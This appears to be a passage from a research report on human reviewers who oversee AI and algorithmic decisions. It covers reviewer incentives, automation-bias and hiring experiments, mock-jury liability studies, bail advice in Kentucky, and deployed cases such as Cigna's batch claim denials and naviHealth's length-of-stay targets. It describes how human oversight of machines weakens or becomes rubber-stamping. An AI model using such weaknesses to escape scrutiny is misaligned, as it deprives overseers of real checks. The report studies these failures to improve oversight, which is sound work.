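Seeded errors might help reviewers catch more of the machine's own errors, regardless of pay, by making errors more common. If the machine is wrong in 0.1% of tasks, seeding errors in another 2% means reviewers see an error about once in 50 tasks instead of once in 1,000. People searching images miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common.

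In tests by Yin and colleagues, their scheme cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and about 70% on protein data. But the reviewers were simulated to behave exactly as the theory predicts, so these are the savings to expect if real reviewers behave the same way.

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) provides some evidence from actual reviewers. Pairs of reviewers checked submitted items for flaws, at first for a flat fee and later in a tournament with bonuses and random audits. After the switch, the share of items they sent back or rejected rose from 41% to 58%, though this could simply mean that they rejected more good items. The audit results are better evidence, as the share of approved items found to be flawed fell from 8.7% to 3.4%. Even so, this is a before-and-after comparison, and the later items may have been better to begin with. Since everything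 changed at once, the comparison also can't show whether the tournament, the bonuses or the audits made the difference.

### Do real reviewers behave like this?

The reviewer in these models wants money, dislikes effort and takes no pride in the work, a description many nurses, judges and engineers would reject. Whether pride solves the problem depends on what people are proud of. If a reviewer values each catch as much as a payment of m, effort in the simple case becomes (R + m)p, which still shrinks as errors become rare. If the reviewer instead values careful work for its own sake, at k per unit of effort, effort becomes Rp + k, and k stays the same as the machine improves.

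According to Knowledge at Wharton, professional norms alone may not sustain reviewers' attention when AI rarely fails. AI may also weaken those norms. Holstein and colleagues cite a study in which working with AI often improved people's performance but could reduce their motivation for the task itself.

Reviewers in the models also know how often the machine is wrong, but the students in Skitka's flight experiment thought their aid was wrong about three times as often as it was. In the simple case, reviewers who made that mistake would work about three times as hard as the theory predicts. Overrating the machine has the opposite effect. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that workers who overrate an AI can cut their effort so much that a more capable AI lowers total output.

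*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the theory predicts. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. A reviewer can therefore check less and still disagree with the AI too often. A model that assumes reviewers never wrongly override the AI leaves out this possibility.

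### What happened when researchers paid people to think

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 online participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence level for each image, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p per correct answer, plus a fixed 3p bonus if they had classified the image themselves. The third also earned 3p per correct answer, plus a 6p bonus if they had classified the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

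| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to work alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly changed behaviour, but some of the change was gaming. Participants told the researchers that they chose to work alone even when they agreed with the AI, because it paid more. Not every match in the second row is gaming, since people who really work alone will often reach the same answer as the AI.

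The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report that accuracy fell with the fixed bonus and rose with the targeted one, both by statistically significant amounts. But both differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish from chance in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people. The most important result for oversight concerns images on which people usually beat the AI, where the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. This is more promising but still uncertain with so few participants.

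People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 15 correct answers per person, compared with 16 without a bonus and 17 with the fixed one. An employer who cares about rare, serious mistakes might accept the lower output, but one who sets volume targets would conclude that the bonus had failed.

### Are people more careful with a worse machine?

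If a reliable machine discourages effort, a less reliable one might produce better joint decisions. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, which a résumé doesn't show directly. Some worked alone, some had an AI described to them as about 75% accurate, and others had one described as about 85% accurate. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and, by one measure, made worse decisions than those with the weaker AI.

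Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different conclusion from the experiment. By Collins's reading, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The two groups with AI did about equally well, but the better AI would have scored 85% without human intervention.

The better AI was wrong in 15% of cases, and the recruiters who used it were wrong in 25.6%. Even if they caught none of its errors, they must have turned at least 12% of its correct recommendations into wrong decisions. They may have been paying less attention, but they were not simply following the AI, and doing so would have served the employer better on this task.

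The weaker AI came out ahead only on a measure based on how confident recruiters were in each decision, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. Collins also points out that one group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other read that its AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". It is unclear whether recruiters responded to these phrases or to the accuracy figures. If the phrases mattered, an employer could keep the better AI and describe its performance in more modest terms.

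The fall in effort is the more believable result, and it fits the theory. But the experiment is weak evidence for choosing a worse machine. It also shows that more effort doesn't always help, because a recruiter who can learn little from a résumé may use it to override good advice.

### How juries judge a doctor who overrules the machine

Malpractice liability resembles the fine that Yin and colleagues exclude from their model. It threatens a doctor with a large loss for a rare mistake, although insurance reduces the loss. But the size of the threat depends on what the machine recommended.

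In 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, with serious harm to the patient, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about an AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for each group.

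| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, the share of people siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher than with no AI in the brain-bleed case and 13 or 14 points higher in the cancer case. When the AI had missed it too, the radiologist fared neither clearly better nor clearly worse than with no AI. Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case, the differences from disclosure were small enough to be due to chance, with about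 136 people in each group.

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right, which would explain why the error rates mattered. Jurors may also reasonably expect a radiologist to look harder after any warning, whatever its source.

These verdicts give radiologists different incentives depending on whether the AI misses a bleed or raises a false alarm. If the radiologist and the AI both miss a bleed, about 50% of jurors side with the patient, which gives the radiologist a good reason to keep searching. That reason weakens if jurors hear that the AI rarely misses anything, because the share falls to 34%. As in the contracting problem, the reward for checking shrinks when the machine is known to be reliable. Radiologists also have an incentive to accept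 the AI's alarms, including false ones. Correctly dismissing a false alarm gains them nothing in court, since no patient sues over it, but wrongly dismissing a true one exposes them to a harsher jury than if there had been no AI.

The jurors made these decisions after reading a short written case, without hearing evidence or deliberating. Most real claims settle out of court, so nobody knows how far AI changes what doctors pay. But fear of a verdict can change a doctor's behaviour even without a trial.

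The pattern extends beyond radiology and American juries. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to rate, on a seven-point scale, how reasonable a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose was after it had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. The study included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

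All three groups rated a doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice below one who accepted it. But the doctor who rejected it had departed from normal practice as well as from the AI. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of agreeing with the AI. American participants rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had advised against it. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. Agreeing with the AI therefore raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose.

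Among German doctors, the AI's support raised the rating of the nonstandard dose by about three-quarters of a point but had a smaller effect on the standard dose, which was not significant. If such doctors advise a court, a doctor who wants to try something unusual will be safer with the AI's backing, and one who wants to overrule the AI will be safer doing so in favour of normal practice. The American results match those of an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), so this attitude is older than the current generation of AI.

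### Defensive medicine

Radiologists who think an AI's flag is wrong may still order another test, because that is often the safest choice for them. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports Bernstein's concern that doctors will practise more defensive medicine, ordering follow-up scans and examinations that add to costs and patients' anxiety.

A rough calculation shows how strong the pressure to order follow-ups might be. Suppose a radiologist orders one whenever the expected loss from a lawsuit exceeds the trouble of ordering it, and without AI this happens when the chance of disease is above 2%. In the brain-bleed case, the AI's flag raises the chance of losing from 56.3% to 72.9%. This lowers the threshold to about 1.5%, so every patient between 1.5% and 2% gets a test that the radiologist would not otherwise have ordered. The calculation assumes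 that patients are equally likely to sue with or without the flag. They may be more likely to sue with it, because *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals keep a permanent record of the AI's findings with the images, where a patient's lawyer could find it.

Screening programmes depend on reviewers who are willing to dismiss false alarms. In the Scottish service described earlier, reviewers dismissed the AI's alarms about 1,290 women. If one of those women later turns out to have had cancer, the reviewer will have dismissed a correct alarm, the error that the mock jurors judged most harshly. A reviewer who worried mainly about being blamed for that could recall far more women, and the service would lose much of the benefit of having a person sort the AI's alarms.

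Changing the workflow can reduce the legal risk. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a second experiment by the same research group, in which 282 mock jurors judged the missed brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care when the scan was read once, with the AI's flag already visible. The share was 53% when the radiologist read the scan once before seeing the flag and again afterwards. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions.

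Jurors reward the AI-second workflow, which didn't improve doctors' final decisions in either trial that tested it. Hospitals may adopt it because it looks careful, whether or not it makes doctors more accurate. The experiment can't show whether jurors cared about the order or just the second look. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein acknowledged that reading every scan twice takes longer, which matters for radiologists who are already short of time.

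### Who takes the blame

Fear of blame affects reviewers even when no lawsuit is likely, as with the Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred to use risk tools they doubted. A reviewer who overrules a machine that was right has to explain the mistake alone, but if the reviewer agrees with a machine that was wrong, the vendor and the manager who bought it share the blame.

Doctors have reason to expect most of the blame even when others share responsibility. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently see physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology. *Radiologist burnout* describes a survey of European radiologists in which 41% expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. In another survey, more than half of breast-imaging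 specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an American Medical Association (AMA) brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. In November 2026 the AMA also called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

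A liability shield's effect on reviewers would depend on whom it covered. If it protected doctors who followed faulty advice but not those who overruled good advice for sound reasons, agreeing with the machine would become safer still, and doctors would have even less reason to catch its mistakes. Protecting any doctor who examined the evidence and recorded a reason would remove that bias, but courts would have to judge whether the reason was genuine. Telling jurors the AI's error rates is simpler. In the brain-bleed experiment, jurors who heard them judged a radiologist who had dismissed a true alarm about as harshly as jurors did when no AI was used.

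## Do reviewers remove a model's discrimination, pass it on or add their own?

Reviewers may doubt a machine, or fear the blame for following it, more in some people's cases than in others. Suppose a model recommends release for 80% of the defendants in each of two groups. Judges overturn 5% of those recommendations in one group and 15% in the other, and accept every recommendation to detain. They release 76% of the first group and 68% of the second, although the model recommended release at the same rate for both.

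Let s be the share of a group that the model recommends for release, h the share of those recommendations that reviewers turn into detention, and l the share of recommendations to detain that they turn into release. Then

**release rate = s(1 − h) + (1 − s)l**

A difference between groups in s comes from the model, and a difference in h or l comes from the reviewers. The final gap alone doesn't identify its source. If the model had recommended release for only 72% of the second group, and judges had overturned 5% of the release recommendations in each group, the judges would again have released about 76% and 68%. A gap also doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in ways that matter to the decision.

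### Bail in Kentucky

In June 2011 Kentucky began advising judges not to demand money bail from defendants whose risk score was low or moderate. Judges could hear the risk levels before then, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effect of the advice from that of the prediction. A judge decided each case in a few minutes by phone, and could override the advice by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

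Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Defendants with high scores, for whom the state gave no advice, served as the comparison group. Among defendants for whom the state advised against money bail, the share who avoided it rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, so judges still required it in roughly half of these cases.

The rise was about as large for people with no risk factors who had been arrested for a misdemeanour. Judges could already see that these people were low-risk, so the advice gave them no new information. Albright suggests that it protected them from blame if a defendant missed court.

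An earlier version of the paper reports that the advice raised the rate of bail without money by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the change, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had avoided money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, Black defendants avoided it about 10 points less often, even though the state gave the same advice about both groups.

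Kentucky's judges, taken together, ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's description of this suggests that individual judges treated similar defendants differently, but there is little evidence of that. When Albright compared defendants who came before the same judges, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the advice less for everyone. If the Black share of one judge's defendants was 10 points higher than another's, that judge's response to the advice was about 4 points smaller.

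In an invented example, one judge follows 90% of release recommendations and another follows 60%, and each treats all defendants alike. If 80% of the white defendants come before the first judge and 80% of the Black defendants before the second, the judges release 84% of the white defendants recommended for release and 66% of the Black ones.

The racial analysis does not appear in the main text of the 2025 version, so it deserves more caution than the main result. But Megan Stevenson had earlier studied the same reform and also traced the racial difference to differences between places. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that judges in Kentucky and Virginia varied greatly in how closely they followed risk recommendations, and that the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates. The finding on incarceration is compatible with Albright's result, because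 some people who avoided money bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home. For the same reason, the racial gap in bail conditions may be larger than the gap in who stayed in jail.

### Experiments with risk scores

Albright compared cases before and after a reform, so other changes in 2011 could have affected the results. Experiments avoid that problem. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites two experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen as evidence that people show racial bias in how they use algorithmic advice. In one, online participants predicted the risk of releasing particular defendants. Using a risk score led to higher risk predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. This shows that a racial gap can arise from how people use a score, but the participants were not judges and their answers did not affect whether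 anyone was jailed.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed preliminary data from a randomised trial with real defendants in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that courts use to predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence if released. The judge received the score in randomly selected cases. They found that the score had little overall effect on decisions or on racial differences. There were signs that it made judges stricter with men rated as risky and more lenient with women, which would widen the gap between the sexes.

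The trial is good evidence about the score's effect in that court. But because it covered only one county, it could not have detected what happened in Kentucky, where most of the racial difference came from judges in different counties responding differently to the same advice. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the same assessment, in Utah, to compare judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone.

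### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and departing from it when it doesn't. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In the first two, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The researchers concluded that they had found no automation bias, although this comparison would not detect excessive trust in both sources. In the second experiment, people followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

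The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate families who received childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may have differed from the public even before the scandal.

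Researchers can easily mistake an existing preference for selective adherence. Suppose a recruiter choosing between an equally good man and woman picks the man 60% of the time without advice, and a recommendation raises the chance of picking the recommended candidate by 10 percentage points. The recruiter will follow 70% of the recommendations to hire the man but only 50% of those to hire the woman, even though both have the same influence. To distinguish selective adherence from an existing preference, researchers need to know what people choose without advice.

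### Professionals in Italy and Germany

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre included such a group. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment, which tested whether human oversight protects people from discrimination. The EU's AI Act relies on oversight partly for that purpose.

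First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an investment to pay back to a lender. Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The better the chosen applicant had done, the more the professional could earn.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality to grade applicants, favouring men strongly and Germans less strongly. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

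The professionals followed the two AIs at the same low rate. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

The AI's influence was small, but it changed who was discriminated against. Professionals working alone favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women instead, and the AI's preference for Germans also swayed their choices against Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Gaudeul and colleagues write that discrimination against men disappeared with the fair AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the same research centre, is more cautious and says the fair AI did not eliminate gender bias.

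The professionals had stated their preferences beforehand, and 60% preferred German applicants. Those preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they used either AI or none. In this, they seem to resemble the recruiter in the invented example, who adds the advice to an existing preference. Gaudeul and colleagues also report that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own, but that would happen even if the advice had the same influence on everyone.

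The fair AI's advice may not have been entirely neutral either, because it still used income, which can differ between men and women. Adding up numbers is also very different from doing a job. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. An employer therefore can't assume that a reviewer who notices discrimination will feel entitled to correct it.

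### When the recommendation breaks a tie

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people followed biased advice much more closely. Their University of Washington study had 528 online participants screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Two of the men were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him.

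Participants first chose candidates without advice, then with recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderately biased AI either favoured white candidates as often as real language models had in the researchers' tests, or reversed that preference. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| AI's recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates | Non-white interview rate as a share of the white rate |
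|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 101% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 102% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% | 71% |
| Severely favour white candidates | 100% | 90% | 58% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 140% |
| Severely favour non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 174% |

With moderate bias, participants reproduced the AI's preferences almost exactly. With severe bias, they resisted it in about one scenario in ten.

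The last column follows from the design of the task. Anyone who picks three of the four qualified men must choose two from one group and one from the other, so even a participant who always favours white candidates interviews one non-white candidate each time. The outcome is therefore less extreme than the 90% figure suggests, but it is still serious. US regulators use a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's, and the ratio is already below that under moderate bias, at 71%.

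Rating the AI's recommendations as poor did little to stop participants from following them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants who gave it poor ratings were still about 45 points less likely to favour white candidates than they were without advice.

Wilson and colleagues also asked some participants to take an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, before screening résumés. This seemed to raise selection of Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs by about 13%. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and in the scenarios with Asian candidates, the main change was that participants chose fewer of them for low-status jobs. These results only weakly support using such tests as training.

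Several differences could explain why these participants followed the AI much more closely than the European professionals did. Unlike the professionals, they had no money at stake and no warning that the AI might discriminate. The European applicants also differed from one another in education, income and interview score, while the four qualified men were nearly interchangeable. When candidates are that similar, a recommendation gives a busy person an easy way to choose. Every recommended candidate is qualified, so no single choice looks wrong, and the discrimination shows only across many choices. Real recruiters might resist more, but they also face shortlists of similar candidates under time pressure.

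*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) found that some models reduced bias in the joint decisions of people and AI, while others increased it. Model architecture also affected how far people conformed to the model.

### Recruiters who searched beyond the list

The best sign that reviewers can reduce a model's bias comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* analyses 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI listed 100 candidates. The recruiter could look through the list before searching the database, or go straight to the search. Either way, the recruiter saw no names, photos or genders.

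The study divides the share of available women who were selected by the share of available men, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

| Who selected the candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone, taking the top of its list | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all contacts | 0.85 |
| – their contacts from the list | 0.79 |
| – their contacts from later searches | 0.88 |

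For the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, taking the AI's top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.71. The recruiters' choices from the same list gave 0.79, which removed a little over a quarter of the shortfall from parity. Their later searches reduced the shortfall by more. Unlike the participants in the résumé experiment, the recruiters could add people the AI hadn't suggested.

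The study's conclusion that people and AI together produced the fairest lists is less certain, because recruiters chose which lists to check, partly by how hard the job seemed. The AI's ratio was 0.71 on the vacancies where they checked and 0.70 across all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped. The skipped vacancies were apparently harder to fill evenly. Recruiters who checked the list did better than those who skipped it by 0.04, and the 0.03 difference between the AI's ratios makes up most of that.

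It is also unclear how recruiters corrected a gender gap without seeing anyone's gender. They may have picked up clues from the CVs or used different criteria from the model's. The study suggests the model may have learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, hiding gender from recruiters may have helped them correct the model, but the study didn't test this because it had no group of recruiters who could see gender.

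Reviewers didn't remove the gap completely. Some of the remaining gap could come from the mix of vacancies, since a month with many jobs in male-dominated trades would lower the ratio even if every choice were fair. But men were over-represented among the people contacted in 85% of job categories, including nursing and childcare. Nobody knows how many of the people contacted were hired. One of the study's two authors works at Jobindex.

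### What an audit of the model misses

Together, these studies suggest that reviewers tend to pass on a model's bias when the cases look alike and the recommendation is the easiest way to choose between them. Reviewers can remove some of that bias when they have information or candidates that did not come from the model. They can create a disparity when they are free to override the model and some do so more often than others.

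An audit of the model alone can't show whether reviewers remove its discrimination, pass it on or add their own. If Kentucky's judges had followed the state's advice in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The gap in actual decisions was 9.3 points, so an audit of the recommendations alone would have missed nearly two-thirds of it.

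Counting overrides is not enough either, because overrides in opposite directions have opposite effects. Suppose a model recommends release for 80 of 100 defendants in each of two groups, and judges override it 12 times in each. If all 12 overrides in one group change release to detention, and all 12 in the other change detention to release, the release rates become 68% and 92%.

| | Group A | Group B |
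|---|---|---|
| Release recommendations turned into detention | 4 | 12 |
| Detention recommendations turned into release | 8 | 0 |
| Total overrides | 12 | 12 |
| Defendants released | 84 | 68 |

The model and the override rate both look fair, but the two groups' release rates differ by 16 points. An auditor who separates the overrides by direction can see that judges use their discretion to help one group and restrict the other. Direction also matters outside the courts, as with the Greek teachers' harsh and lenient marks.

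Lenient overrides are also easier to audit than harsh ones. When a judge releases someone against advice, the court soon learns whether that person comes back, and wrongful releases make the news. Nobody finds out what someone detained against advice would have done if released, so an auditor needs a randomised trial or strong statistical assumptions to assess those decisions.

The audit should compare reviewers with one another as well as check how each one treats different groups. In Kentucky, an auditor who looked only for judges treating similar defendants differently would have found little and missed the larger difference between judges. Training individual judges to be impartial would not have closed that gap, but getting judges in different counties to follow the advice at similar rates might have.

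Comparing how often reviewers overturn recommendations for different groups requires many cases. An auditor needs about 140 recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between overturn rates of 5% and 15%. If the rates are 5% and 7%, the auditor needs about 2,200 in each group, which is more than many individual reviewers will handle in a year.

*Triage Score* points out that a defendant whom a judge decides to release may stay in jail because of other charges, an immigration case or a need for detoxification. If these obstacles are more common in one group, equal decisions will still lead to unequal time in jail, so an audit should record who was actually freed.

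## What happened in deployed systems where a person had to sign off?

Few organisations publish audits of their reviewers, so most of what is known about review in deployed systems comes from leaked documents, lawsuits and accident investigations. The known cases are therefore mainly ones that went wrong. They can't be used to estimate how often review fails, but they can show the details of a failure: what the reviewer saw, how long they had, what they risked by disagreeing, and who took the blame.

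### Cigna's batch denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at the insurer Cigna handled these reviews. A system called PXDX compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. When a claim didn't match, it went to a company doctor, who signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

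According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Spending a minute on each of those would have taken about 2,000 hours, a full working year.

More care would not have helped much unless the doctors also opened the files. A doctor who hasn't seen a medical record can't notice that it contradicts the denial, so the catch rate for such errors must be close to zero. Disagreeing also took time away from other cases. In one minute spent reading a file, a doctor could have cleared 50 others, and Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PXDX cases they had handled.

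The cost of a proper review may explain why nobody opened the files. Former Cigna executives said that an ordinary denial, screened by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying. That would save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, which is less than a proper review would have cost.

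Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the file and found the test necessary.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but said the system only picked out claims that Cigna had a right to deny. That may be true of many of them, and there is no public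 count of wrongful denials. But if most of the denials were correct, it was because the list was accurate, since the doctors' signatures added no further check.

### Length-of-stay targets at naviHealth

Staff at naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, knew much more about their patients. The company manages rehabilitation care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to America's public health insurance for older people. Ross and Herman (2023), in a series for the health news site STAT, described how naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. The algorithm compares the patient with six million others in a database.

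Case managers, including licensed therapists, collected the records, ran the algorithm and recommended more care or an end to payment. A physician reviewer then made the final decision. One case manager had 27 patients, or 40 in a busy week, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly.

Internal documents show that in 2022 naviHealth wanted case managers to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with a combined prediction of 100 days could stay a total of no more than 101 days.

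If a case manager has 27 patients and the algorithm predicts 17 days for each, the total is 459 days, and a 1% margin allows fewer than five extra days for the whole group. One patient who needs another week would exceed that margin unless someone else leaves early. LeadingAge, an association that represents nursing homes, told a Senate inquiry about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that.

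Short stays can offset long ones, but not reliably. If stays typically differ from the prediction by eight days (an invented figure), the total for 27 patients will typically differ by about 42 days. A case manager who gave every patient the right length of stay would miss the target about 46% of the time, even if the predictions were right on average. With 300 patients, the manager would still miss it about 36% of the time. Managers who wanted to be sure of meeting the target would have to cut some stays short.

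Former employees said people who missed the target risked discipline. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. Case managers knew the patients but could only request longer stays, not approve them, and those Ross and Herman interviewed said most of their requests failed. In 2021 staff complained that one physician reviewer kept overturning their recommendations for more care. A supervisor answered that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

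UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. It says medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria. It also says the 1% target is based on company-wide data, is one of several performance measures and does not apply to individual patients. naviHealth says it trains its physician reviewers to read every document in a case. Several of the former employees found the algorithm useful for understanding what patients needed, but objected to managers who treated its estimate as a deadline.

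### What the denial figures can show

In July 2026, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to the insurer UnitedHealthcare. They said that its denial rate for admission to skilled nursing facilities had more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth, and that it had reversed 99.7% of the denials that patients or providers appealed. The insurers had all insisted that people made the final denials, but the subcommittee had documented ways in which employees may have been pressured to follow the machine's recommendations.

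The doubling is suggestive, but UnitedHealth changed more than its software when it bought naviHealth. The letter also reports that in June 2024 UnitedHealthcare denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. According to evidence the company has given in court, naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those hospitals, so an insurer can evidently deny a lot of care without this tool.

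The American Hospital Association summarised a federal inspector's report of June 2026 on requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. naviHealth denied 14% of requests, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. These figures cover admission decisions, but nH Predict's most disputed role is in deciding when a stay should end.

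Reversal rates are also easy to misread. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among denials that weren't appealed could be far lower.

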